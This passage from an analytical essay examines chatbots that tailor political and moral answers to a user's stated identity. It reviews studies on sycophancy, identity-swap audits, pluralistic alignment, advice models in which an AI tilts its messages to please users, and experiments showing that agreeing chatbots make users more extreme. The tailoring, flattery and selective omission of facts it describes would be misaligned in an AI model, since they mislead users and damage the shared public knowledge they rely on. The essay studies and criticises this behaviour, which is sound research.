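This requires m to be above roughly 57%. A leaflet that reached a cross-section of voters would therefore do harm, while one that reached only the intended readers could do a lot of good. The published version of the research, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013), likewise concludes that the penalty from voters who receive the wrong message can cancel out the benefits of targeting.

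Voters can also punish a politician for changing position. Gooch (2022), in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism*, surveyed 2,694 people about a candidate's policy on asylum seekers. Respondents liked the candidate less, and thought the candidate less competent, if the policy changed between the campaign and taking office. *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* found in experiments that the penalty depends on the issue and fades with time. These studies concern changes over time, which a politician can explain by pointing to new evidence. A politician caught telling two groups opposite things on the same day cannot use that excuse, so the penalty could well be larger.

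Ambiguity is safer because a politician can give every audience the same vague statement. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, asked 1,001 American adults to choose between pairs of candidates on government services. One candidate took an exact position on a seven-point scale, such as a medium increase. The other promised an increase or a decrease without saying how large. People chose the vague candidate about half the time, so vagueness did not reduce a candidate's support on average.

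Vagueness helped most when the two candidates' positions were on opposite sides of the voter's. For example, a voter might want services to stay as they are, while one candidate promises a medium increase and the other an unspecified cut. The cut could be small, medium or large, so the middle of its range is as far from the voter's position as the medium increase is. In cases like this, 64% of people chose the vague candidate when neither candidate had a party label, and 62% when both did.

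But when the precise candidate stood in the middle of the vague candidate's range, only 32% chose the vague candidate in the absence of party labels. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that people may have read the comparison as a criticism of vagueness, since the candidates differed in no other way.

Party labels made vague candidates more attractive. People assumed that a vague candidate from their own party was close to their own view, but did not assume that a vague candidate from the other party was as far from it as possible. Replacing a precise candidate with a vague one centred on the same position raised support by only a net 2.1 percentage points with party labels and 0.8 without.

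It may not carry over to well-known politicians either. Simas found in *Medicare for All, Some, or None?* that being vague about health care gave Kamala Harris little or no advantage over two of her main rivals for the 2020 Democratic nomination, and put her at a disadvantage against Elizabeth Warren among some voters.

### Where the comparison with chatbots holds

Raters in preference training are somewhat like voters who rarely learn how a policy turned out. A rater who compares two answers about a tax increase will probably never find out which recommendation would have worked. If raters favour answers that agree with them, as Sharma and colleagues found, training can reward the popular answer over the better one.

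But pandering means choosing to speak against one's own judgement, and a chatbot's answers don't establish that it has made such a choice. A model can also tailor its answers without a motive, whereas human speakers in one of the experiments didn't tailor what they said when they had no wish to get on with the listener.

Chatbot replies are also more private than campaign leaflets. If a candidate promises one town higher spending and another lower taxes, a journalist can compare the two leaflets. A chatbot's reply usually reaches only the person who asked, so no one else can object. Tailoring can still fail when a user disagrees with their own group, just as it can when a leaflet goes to the wrong voter.

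Researchers can detect tailoring more easily in a chatbot than in a politician. They can run an identity-swap test on a model, asking the same question again and changing only the user's stated identity. They can't do this with a senator, who would remember meeting the same voter under a different party affiliation.

The saying-is-believing effect has no exact counterpart in language models either. A speaker's memory may shift after a conversation, but a model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during a chat. Telling a conservative that a tax increase is a mistake therefore doesn't alter what the model tells the next user. An earlier answer can influence later ones within the same chat, though, as Wang and Koch found with GPT-4o. That influence ends with the conversation unless the product saves the answer to memory or the developer later uses the chat for training.

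## When is adapting to the user legitimate?

Adapting an answer is legitimate when it helps the user understand or apply the same information anyone else would get. It is hard to defend when it leaves two people with different beliefs about the same question only because of who they are. The table applies this test to six layers of an answer to the tax question.

| Layer | Easy to defend | Hard to defend |
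|---|---|---|
| Language and tone | Plainer words for a teenager | Praising the user's politics as common sense |
| Examples | A farm for a farmer | Only examples in which the tax does harm |
| Order | Investment first, for a user who asked about growth | Burying one side's arguments at the end |
| Facts | The tax rules where the user lives | Leaving out capital flight for a progressive |
| Confidence | The same uncertainty in more technical terms | "May" for one user and "will" for another |
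| Conclusion | The policy that best fits values the user has listed | Opposite overall recommendations |

### From tone to conclusion

Adapting tone to the user is usually legitimate, and models can sometimes do it without changing their judgement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on personal disputes. Seven used significantly more validating language in personalised answers, but none significantly changed how it assigned blame. But Jain and colleagues found that a stored profile made some models much less likely to suggest that the user was at fault.

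Examples need more care because a vivid one can work as an argument. A farmer may understand a wealth tax best through a farming example, but a story about a family selling its land to pay the tax also suggests that the tax is harmful. The order of considerations matters less if all the important ones appear, though it still has some effect because people who stop reading early see only one side.

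Leaving out facts is more serious. Stricter air-quality rules, as in the news report described earlier, can raise both investment in renewable energy and manufacturers' costs. A chatbot could tell a progressive only about the investment and a conservative only about the costs. Every sentence would be true, but neither user would learn that there was a trade-off. An answer that spends four sentences on the costs and half a sentence on the investment can have a similar effect. Users may weigh the two facts differently depending on their politics, but they need to know both.

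Confidence should depend on the evidence, which is the same whoever asks. The conclusion should vary only when the question calls for an answer based on the user's own values or circumstances.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They call a response sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift damages "epistemic integrity". This damage can be weaker factual grounding, misplaced confidence, inconsistency or the loss of relevant alternatives. A friendly tone alone doesn't count, and neither does changing a view in response to new evidence. The rule sensibly covers answers that are accurate but selective, but it is hard to apply to a single answer because a reader can't see how the model would have answered somebody else.

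### Showing both users both answers

We can deal with that difficulty by asking whether two users, shown both answers, would agree that the chatbot told them the same thing, even if they didn't like the answers.

Suppose a chatbot discussing a tax increase tells a progressive about revenue and fairness before investment and capital flight, and reverses the order for a conservative. If the evidence and conclusion are the same, both users would probably agree that they got the same message. They clearly wouldn't if it recommended the increase to one and advised the other against it. They could also object if neither answer took a side, but one listed mostly benefits and the other mostly drawbacks.

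Abortion is harder because even the vocabulary can imply a moral position. When asked whether abortion should be legal, a chatbot could begin with the moral status of the fetus for one user and with a woman's control over her body for another. This is legitimate if both answers cover both arguments. But adapting the language is safe only when the choice of words doesn't imply an answer to part of the dispute. If one answer says "unborn child" throughout and the other says "fetus", the users may reasonably say that they read different things.

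Different answers can also be legitimate if they apply the same rule to different facts. Two people who ask whether abortion is legal where they live may get opposite replies. If each reply names the place, both users can see why the replies differ and accept that both are correct.

The test can't detect a fault that both answers share, so a model with a fixed political lean would pass it. Partisans may also disagree about whether two answers match. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Republicans and Democrats perceived different amounts of slant in the same models, so developers would need judgements from many people on each side.

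### Voting advice

Someone who asks a chatbot which party fits their values is asking it to tailor its answer to them. Germany's Wahl-o-Mat website does this openly, comparing each voter's answers with the same party positions. Two voters may get different results, but only because they gave different answers, so they could agree that the website treated them alike.

Zilinsky (2026), in *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models*, asked 12 models whether a user should vote for a Democrat or a Republican. The advice was unbiased when the user was liberal on both social and economic issues, or conservative on both. It leaned towards the Democrats when the user's values didn't clearly fit either party.

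| User | Democrat recommended | Republican recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Could support either party | 42% | 34% |
| Disagrees with both parties | 27.9% | 15.1% |

For users who disagreed with both parties, eight models had a significant lean. Six favoured the Democrats, while models from xAI and DeepSeek tended to recommend the Republicans.

A chatbot's recommendation of a party can be unjustified even if the chatbot has no partisan lean. Suppose a user is economically conservative and socially liberal, and the parties differ equally on both kinds of issue. The user's values favour the Republicans if economic policy counts for more than half of the decision, and the Democrats if it counts for less. The user hasn't revealed how much weight they give economic policy, so a chatbot that names a party has chosen that weight itself. It would do better to ask which issues matter more to the user,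 or to give the answer for each case.

Some models also recommended a party when the user said only "I worry a lot about crime". Their recommendations followed what political scientists call issue ownership, the association of an issue with one party. Zilinsky treats this as a sign that the models recognise how the parties differ. But someone can worry about crime without preferring Republican policies on it, so the models have filled in part of the user's opinion from a stereotype.

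### Why adapt at all?

A model's default moral advice can suit some traditions better than others, as the religious dilemmas showed, so giving everyone the same answer favours people who already agree with the default. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, argue that people can legitimately disagree about the values that should guide a model. They propose letting users personalise it within limits set by governments and the organisations that provide it.

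Adaptation can also help people understand views they oppose. In moral reframing, a speaker argues for a position in terms of the listener's moral values instead of the speaker's own. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) reviews experiments in which this made arguments more persuasive. For example, liberals supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help to overcome inequality than after reading about patriotism and American power. In another study, door-to-door campaigners for abortion rights persuaded people by asking about their moral values and then appealing to one of those values.

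Reframing is nearly the opposite of opinion tailoring, because the speaker keeps the conclusion and changes the reasons, often to defend something the listener dislikes. It seems to take deliberate effort. Fewer than 10% of the people Feinberg and Willer asked to persuade the other side appealed to that side's values, even when they could win a cash prize. Yet when they had to choose between two ready-made arguments, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives correctly picked the reframed one as more persuasive.

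Feinberg and Willer acknowledge that some studies found inconsistent effects. *The Argument and Some Objections* questions the underlying theory, because the evidence that groups differ in their moral psychology may be weak. Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) found that moral frames made people less willing to compromise, which suggests that moral arguments can deepen divisions as well as reduce them.

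Reframing can also be insincere if speakers appeal to values they reject. Feinberg and Willer note that totalitarian regimes used it, and conclude that it is "no more moral than the ends to which it is put". A chatbot can avoid much of this problem by explaining instead of persuading. It could tell a liberal both that some supporters of military spending see the armed forces as a route out of poverty and that others emphasise patriotism.

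### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for adaptation. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems that can represent people with different values, and the paper distinguishes three ways to do this. The first is named after the "Overton window", the range of views the public considers acceptable.

| Kind | What the model does | Example for the tax question |
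|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Everyone reads the main arguments for and against |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a given perspective | A user who requests a progressive answer gets one |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | If 60% of the population supports the increase, so do 60% of replies |

Overton pluralism fits the both-answers test best, because the content of the response doesn't depend on who asks. Its main difficulty is deciding which answers are reasonable. If the range is too wide, the model creates a false balance between strong and weak views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has.

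Distributional pluralism would be a poor basis for advice. If the model supports the increase 60% of the time and two people each ask once, there is a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) that they get opposite answers. Neither could rely on the reply, though this isn't tailoring because identity plays no part. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating or studying a population.

Steerable pluralism is the kind of pluralism closest to opinion tailoring. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalization as a form of it, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues observe that some researchers study "steerability" where others study sycophancy. Steerability and sycophancy can look identical, so it matters who chose the perspective. A user who asks for the progressive case has chosen it, but when a model infers a perspective from a party label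 and presents the result as its overall judgement, the model has made the choice and the user may not notice.

### Averages and omissions

Steering a model towards a group can misrepresent the group's members. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small models to each of 13 American demographic groups by training them on replies that argued, without hedging, for the group's most common answer to a survey question. If 55% of a group supports a tax increase, this training teaches the model to argue for it every time, even though 45% of the group gave a different answer.

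The training also worked only partly. On new questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the most effective method raised the rate at which models matched the intended group from 29.1% to 40.6%. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled that gap. Training also changed how sycophantic the models were in unrelated conversations with no information about the user's identity, and these changes differed between groups. Adapting a model's opinions can therefore have side effects that a test of those opinions would miss.

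*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points to a less crude option, which is to apply Overton pluralism within a group. A Catholic who asked about assisted dying could then learn both what the Church teaches and how Catholics disagree.

Omissions are harder for users to correct than stereotypes, because a user can reject a wrong guess about their views but can't notice a missing fact. One remedy is to write the content before the model learns who is asking. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, built a system that works in three steps:

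1. It finds statements of identity in the question and checks whether each one affects the information needed.
2. It removes the irrelevant ones and generates an answer.
3. It can then adapt the presentation, but it keeps the original answer if the meaning has changed.

Removing irrelevant identity cues reduced the differences in answer quality by an average of 77% across 18 identities and four sets of questions. Telling the models to ignore identity worked less reliably, and made the differences 32% larger on a test of harmful requests. These tests had objective standards, such as factual accuracy. The final check would be much harder on a contested question, because someone would have to decide whether a change of emphasis had changed the meaning.

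Selective answers can also leave people with less shared knowledge. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that personalised content can fragment public discourse. Two neighbours can disagree productively about a tax if both know that it would raise revenue and might discourage investment. If each has heard only one of these points, they first have to convince each other that both points are worth taking seriously.

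### If moral truth depends on a framework

Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a framework, such as Catholic ethics or utilitarianism. "Assisted dying is wrong" could then be true for a Catholic and false for a utilitarian, much as "it is noon" can be true in London and false in New York. On this view, a chatbot that gave the two users opposite answers might be telling both of them the truth.

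Relativism supports different verdicts for different users only if the truth of a moral claim depends on the framework of the person who hears or assesses it. If truth depends on the framework of the person acting, a question about a stranger's assisted death has the same answer whoever asks. If it depends on the speaker's framework, the chatbot's own framework should count, and it may not have one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable standpoint.

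Even in that case, the chatbot can give everyone the same answer by stating the framework behind each verdict. It could say that if you accept Catholic teaching, assisted dying is wrong, and that if you judge acts only by their effects on well-being, it may be permissible. Both relativists and people who believe in a single moral truth can accept these statements, because neither depends on which framework is correct. A Catholic who disagrees with the Church can also see that the first verdict comes from Church teaching. When a user has already named a framework and asked what it implies, the chatbot can answer for that framework alone.

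Conditional answers meet much of the relativist's point, but they can make every framework look equally respectable. "If you believe some people are born to serve, slavery is acceptable" may be a valid inference, but a responsible adviser wouldn't present it as an option. A shared framework also doesn't settle factual questions. Utilitarians may disagree about legalising assisted dying because they disagree about whether it would put pressure on vulnerable patients, and the chatbot should give all of them the same evidence about that risk.

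In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) propose a standard that doesn't depend on whether relativism is true. They would require a model to stay within an acceptable range of verdicts, give adequate reasons, treat morally similar cases consistently and make only reasonable mistakes. They wouldn't require it to reach one correct verdict, because reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems. They also want users or communities to be able to steer the model within those limits. Steering and consistency could conflict if two users steered the model to opposite verdicts on the same case. The model can resolve the conflict by stating the framework behind each verdict, because the two verdicts then answer different questions, each about what follows from a particular framework.

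### Can models tell when identity matters?

A model can adapt appropriately only if it can tell which facts about the user are relevant. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss this ability as part of moral competence, which means giving acceptable answers for morally relevant reasons, whereas moral performance requires only acceptable answers. In a *Nature* paper, the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others call for tests that vary relevant and irrelevant details separately (UAB Reporter, 2026). For example, planning a surprise party can justify deceiving a spouse, whatever day of the week it is. Similarly, a patient's religion can be relevant to their medical care, but not to whether a tax increase would reduce investment.

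Good answers alone don't establish moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Such a model could give one user a well-worded conditional answer and the next an unconditional verdict tailored to that user.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence. Morally irrelevant changes to a case altered how many relevant features eight models listed, but barely altered what those features meant. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, by contrast, retelling a story changed about a quarter of the verdicts. The results are compatible, because a model can list the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently.

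Researchers have paid less attention to whether a model knows when to ask for more information. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of five dimensions of moral competence, but only 3 of the 69 papers Snoswell and colleagues reviewed tested it. It would be especially useful when the Catholic asks "Should I agree to this?", because the chatbot could ask which kind of answer they want.

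## Can advice be trusted if it differs by listener?

Advice is evidence about a question only when the adviser would probably have answered differently if the facts had been different. People can learn little about the facts from an answer that depends mainly on who is listening, even when it happens to be right.

Suppose two people want to know whether a tax increase on the wealthy would raise a lot of revenue, and both think the chance is 50%. A consistent adviser says yes 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, whoever asks. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For someone who starts at 50%, it reduces to:

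belief after a yes = chance of a yes if true ÷ (chance of a yes if true + chance of a yes if false)

For the consistent adviser, this gives 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. The table compares this adviser with one that tailors its answers.

| Adviser and user | Yes if true | Yes if false | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, any user | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Tailoring, left-wing user | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
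| Tailoring, right-wing user | 15% | 5% | 75% | 47% |

The left-wing user hears a yes 90% of the time, so a yes should barely change their mind. The same is true of a no for the right-wing user, who usually hears one. An unwelcome answer is much stronger evidence, because tailoring can't explain it, but each user gets one only 10% of the time. Someone who always followed the tailoring adviser would be right 55% of the time, compared with 80% if they followed the consistent one.

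Users who wrongly assume that the adviser is consistent do worse. After the usual answers, the left-wing user is 80% sure that the tax would raise a lot of revenue and the right-wing user is 80% sure that it wouldn't. Their estimates are 60 points apart, although the advice justifies a difference of only about 6.

Advice can differ by listener and still be useful. Suppose users ask an adviser whether a claim is true. The adviser says yes to left-wing users 90% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false, and to right-wing users 70% and 10% of the time. If both users start out 50% confident in the claim, a yes should raise the left-wing user's confidence to 75% and the right-wing user's to 87.5%. Both can learn from the answer if they know how often the adviser says yes to people like them when claims are true and when they are false.

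### An adviser that also wants to please

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) develops an economic model of this problem. In the model, an AI knows more than the user about some fact that affects the user's welfare. The AI values both accuracy and how well off the user believes they are, so it has a reason to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to be true, much as an official in the models of pandering has a reason to choose the popular policy.

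Sophisticated users expect the AI to tilt its messages toward their politics, and they correct for the predictable part of the tilt. They still learn less than they would from an impartial adviser, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. Unsuspecting users mistake the tilt for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. In the model, this produces polarization and radicalization.

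An older model of "cheap talk" by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel shows why even a listener who can't be fooled loses information. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses it as a benchmark for chatbots. Suppose the true answer is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the adviser wants the listener's estimate to be 0.12 too high. A listener who knows this will not believe an exact figure. The adviser can credibly convey only whether the number is below or above 0.26, and the listener then guesses the middle of that range, 0.13 or 0.63. If the number is exactly 0.26, the adviser would like a guess of 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong range. With a bias of 0.01 the adviser can distinguish seven ranges, and with a bias of 0.25 or more it can convey nothing.

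Egorov and Sonin also conclude that better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice. In their analysis, greater sophistication helps users interpret the advice but can make the advice itself worse, perhaps because an AI has to exaggerate more to please people who discount what it tells them. They find that the distortion matters most when what users want to be true differs from what they believe, as with a progressive who hopes the tax will raise revenue but doubts it. The AI presumably has less reason to tilt its advice to someone who already believes what they would like to be true.

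These results assume that the AI pursues aims strategically. A model that tailors because it has learned which views go with which labels would not adjust to its users' sophistication. The loss of information doesn't depend on a motive, though, since the calculation with the two advisers used only the rates at which they say yes.

Those rates are hard to measure for contested questions. Researchers can change the user described in a prompt, but they can't change whether a tax increase would raise revenue, so an identity-swap test measures how much an answer depends on the listener, not on the facts. Egorov and Sonin show that, within their model, researchers can recover how much it depends on the facts by varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately.

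### Can users correct for it?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who update their beliefs perfectly. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with one of two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot gives whatever best supports the user's opinion, inventing it if necessary. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often users became 99% sure of something false.

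Unsuspecting users were almost never misled by an impartial chatbot, but were misled half the time by one that was always sycophantic. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were misled much less often. When 10% to 50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, these users were still misled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above that level, they noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the chatbot.

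The remaining risk for these informed users is small, since an ideal reasoner who is 99% sure is wrong only about 1% of the time on average. But the simulation suggests that selectively presented facts are harder for them to detect than fabricated ones, which matters because political tailoring can consist entirely of true statements. The simulated chatbot responded to stated opinions, so the results don't directly cover identity labels.

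Real users don't seem to correct for tailoring as well as the ideal users above. Participants in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) could not tell whether they had talked to a personalised chatbot or a standard one, and rated the two as about equally sycophantic. They noticed that the chatbot's opinions had moved towards theirs, but greatly underestimated how far. In two experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng (2025) found that participants trusted a sycophantic model more and rated its responses more highly. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a voting-advice chatbot, one interviewee named echoed opinions and a lack of disagreement as warning signs, but few interviewees questioned what the chatbot told them.

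The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) that trust is valuable only when people place it in something trustworthy, so a survey of how much people trust an institution doesn't show whether they should. Cheng's result illustrates this, because the property that made the model less reliable also made people trust it more.

### When people suspect the adviser's politics

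If users can't detect a political tilt, somebody could warn them about it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested such warnings on 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 had three rounds of conversation to persuade each person of the view most academic economists hold, with instructions not to make up evidence. Before the conversation, people saw one of four things:

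- no warning
- a general warning that AI systems may be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed
- the same partisan warning, plus true statements and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, 28% less than with no warning. The general warning made no detectable difference. People given the longer warning wrote more, argued back more, and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less.

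Everyone in the experiment began with a misconception, so some would probably have given a more moderate answer the second time even without a conversation. The 1.20 points may therefore overstate how persuasive the chatbot was. The warnings were assigned at random, so the differences between groups are more reliable.

The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, and the warnings made people less likely to accept a correction that most economists would endorse. A warning about an adviser's politics doesn't help people tell the adviser's good arguments from bad ones, though it can be reasonable to discount an adviser who leans towards the other side.

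*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a larger effect from a warning that named no party. Participants read that someone can prompt an AI to persuade or manipulate them, and that it may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by about 48% without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable additional effect. The warning may have worked better than DiGiuseppe and Robison's general one because it suggested a motive to persuade, whereas theirs described bias that remained despite efforts to remove it.

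Both experiments mostly used chatbots that argued against the user, whereas a tailoring chatbot agrees. People may be less willing to discount an answer they like. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed economic growth and the environment with a chatbot. Average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that always supported the participant's view and 4.56 for one that always opposed it. Only the opposing chatbot was clearly less trusted than the others, so constant agreement apparently aroused little suspicion.

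People may also dislike the most informative answers. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, assigned chatbots a party and a position on an issue. Participants were less satisfied with the conversations when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them or one from the other party agreed. A position against the adviser's usual side is like the rare unwelcome answer in the table, which was much stronger evidence than the expected one.

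No experiment seems to have shown people the answers a chatbot gave to users with different politics and then measured their trust. The closest evidence comes from a participant in Song and colleagues' study, who called the opposing chatbot unreliable because it had adopted her opinion after she questioned it once. That chatbot had to switch sides whenever a participant did. She could see the inconsistency because both answers were in her own conversation.

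### Consistent but wrong

An adviser can give everyone the same answer and still be uninformative. If it said yes to 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones, whoever was asking, it would pass every identity-swap test, but a yes would raise the probability of a claim only from 50% to 53%. An adviser that said yes to 20% of true claims and 80% of false ones could be just as consistent across listeners. It would mislead anyone who took its answers at face value, though someone who knew its record could believe the opposite of what it said.

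An adviser must still be consistent across users if its answers are to mean the same thing to everyone. If the adviser is informative, the weight of its yes and the weight of its no as evidence together determine how often it says yes to true claims and to false ones. So if both answers carry the same weight for two users, the adviser must say yes to true claims equally often for both, and likewise for false claims.

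People struggle to judge an adviser's record unless somebody tells them the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People rarely get such feedback on contested political questions, so they are unlikely to discover a chatbot's consistent slant from experience.

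A consistent slant can also influence people without any false statements. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people read accurate summaries of history that chatbots had written in reply to neutral questions. Their political opinions shifted slightly. Aldahoul and colleagues found a shift of 3.5 percentage points towards a model's position after a conversation, but detected no effect when they did not steer the models. An ordinary chatbot's slant may therefore have only a small influence, which probably depends on the format.

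### Who can compare the answers?

Because chatbot replies are private, outsiders have to do most of the comparing of what different users are told. *Truthful AI Advisors* treats chatbots as cheap talk partly because a chatbot can't commit to a policy that outsiders have verified. A developer can come closer to that commitment by publishing a rule and letting outsiders test it.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its guiding principle has to stay secret for the action to succeed. He was writing about politics and law, but his test, when extended to chatbots, separates acceptable adaptation from tailoring quite well. A chatbot can tell a user that it chose a farming example because the user farms, and the example remains just as useful. If it said that it recommended a tax because the user is a progressive, the recommendation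 would lose most of its value as advice.

John Rawls's idea of public reason is that, on fundamental political questions, citizens and officials should offer reasons that people with different religions and philosophies could reasonably accept. This duty concerns the use of political power, so it doesn't obviously apply to a private company's chatbot. But in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls also allowed people to argue from beliefs they attribute to their listener, provided they are sincere and say openly that they don't assert those beliefs themselves. A chatbot could meet that condition by stating whose values an argument relies on.

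This kind of openness lets a user see how the chatbot reached one answer, but someone still has to check what it tells other people. Researchers can do this with simulated users, as Bisbee and colleagues did. Cen and colleagues' audit of the 2024 American election also produced an open dataset, which MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* presents as a resource for studying how models respond to users during elections. Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that such research should accompany every election in the United States. Podimata has since joined Adam Berinsky and Charles Stewart III in another study of election answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that they considered it too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

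Auditors also have to keep testing the product that people actually use. CyberScoop reports that between two rounds of a study of election answers, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election queries in private browsing mode and gave only links. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that a model's sycophancy can depend on whether researchers reach it through a programming interface or the public chatbot.

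## Does tailored conversation polarize users?

Tailoring could polarize people through a chain of four links:

1. A user reveals a political view or identity.
2. The chatbot's answer moves towards it.
3. The user becomes more certain of the view or adopts a more extreme version of it.
4. The same thing happens on the other side, so the two groups drift apart.

Timoneda found that chatbots tailor some of their answers to scripted users, but this doesn't establish that tailoring changes anyone's views. Researchers have tested with real people whether a chat draws out their existing views and whether agreement makes them more extreme. They know much less about the effects on whole groups over time, because most of the experiments involve a single session.

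Polarization can mean that people's positions move apart or that the two camps come to dislike each other more. A conversation may affect one without the other.

### Asking one-sided questions

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), an early experiment, compared chatbots with ordinary web search. In it, 115 Americans researched universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt, and then wrote a short essay. Some used a search engine, and others used one of two neutral chatbots based on GPT-4. All the systems drew on the same 47 documents about each topic.

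For each person, the researchers took the percentage of queries that favoured the person's existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5 points for web search and 15 to 16 points for the chatbots, so people revealed more of their own views in a chat. However, stated attitudes barely changed in any group, and chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than the others'. Chatbot users did more strongly prefer a new article on their own side to one on the opposing side.

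In a second experiment, where some of the chatbots took a side, people's queries were much more one-sided when the chatbot shared their view, with a difference of 43 points compared with 16 for a neutral chatbot. This suggests a feedback loop, since one-sided questions would give a tailoring chatbot more to agree with. Attitudes moved 0.27 points further in their original direction on a six-point scale with the agreeing chatbot and not at all with the neutral one, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Sharma, Liao and Xiao also reused the neutral group from their first experiment instead of assigning everyone at random at the same time, which weakens the comparison.

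### More certain and more extreme

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of agreement more directly, in three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o about gun control or, for comparison, about cats and dogs. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the person's view and another to question it, and gave a third no special instructions.

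*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points. If extremity means distance from the middle of the scale, and both sides responded equally, agreeing chatbots would leave supporters and opponents of gun control about 5.4 points further apart. That is a small change on a 100-point scale, though it came from one short conversation.

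GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. This result matters more for everyday use because few people tell a chatbot to validate their politics. The experiment is good evidence that agreement can make people more extreme, but not that an ordinary chatbot agrees enough to do so. Chatbots may raise people's certainty more easily than their extremity. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule, and an unmodified chatbot raised their confidence about as much as a sycophantic one. The task was not political, so participants had no loyalties to defend.

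The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues tested the effect of one-sided facts separately from that of simple validation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that 1,183 people talked to agreeing or challenging chatbots, some of which offered facts while others only validated or disagreed. Attitudes ended up more extreme after agreement than after a challenge, but only when the chatbots offered facts. This makes the selective answers described in earlier sections a bigger concern than flattery, since a chatbot can omit inconvenient facts without sounding sycophantic.

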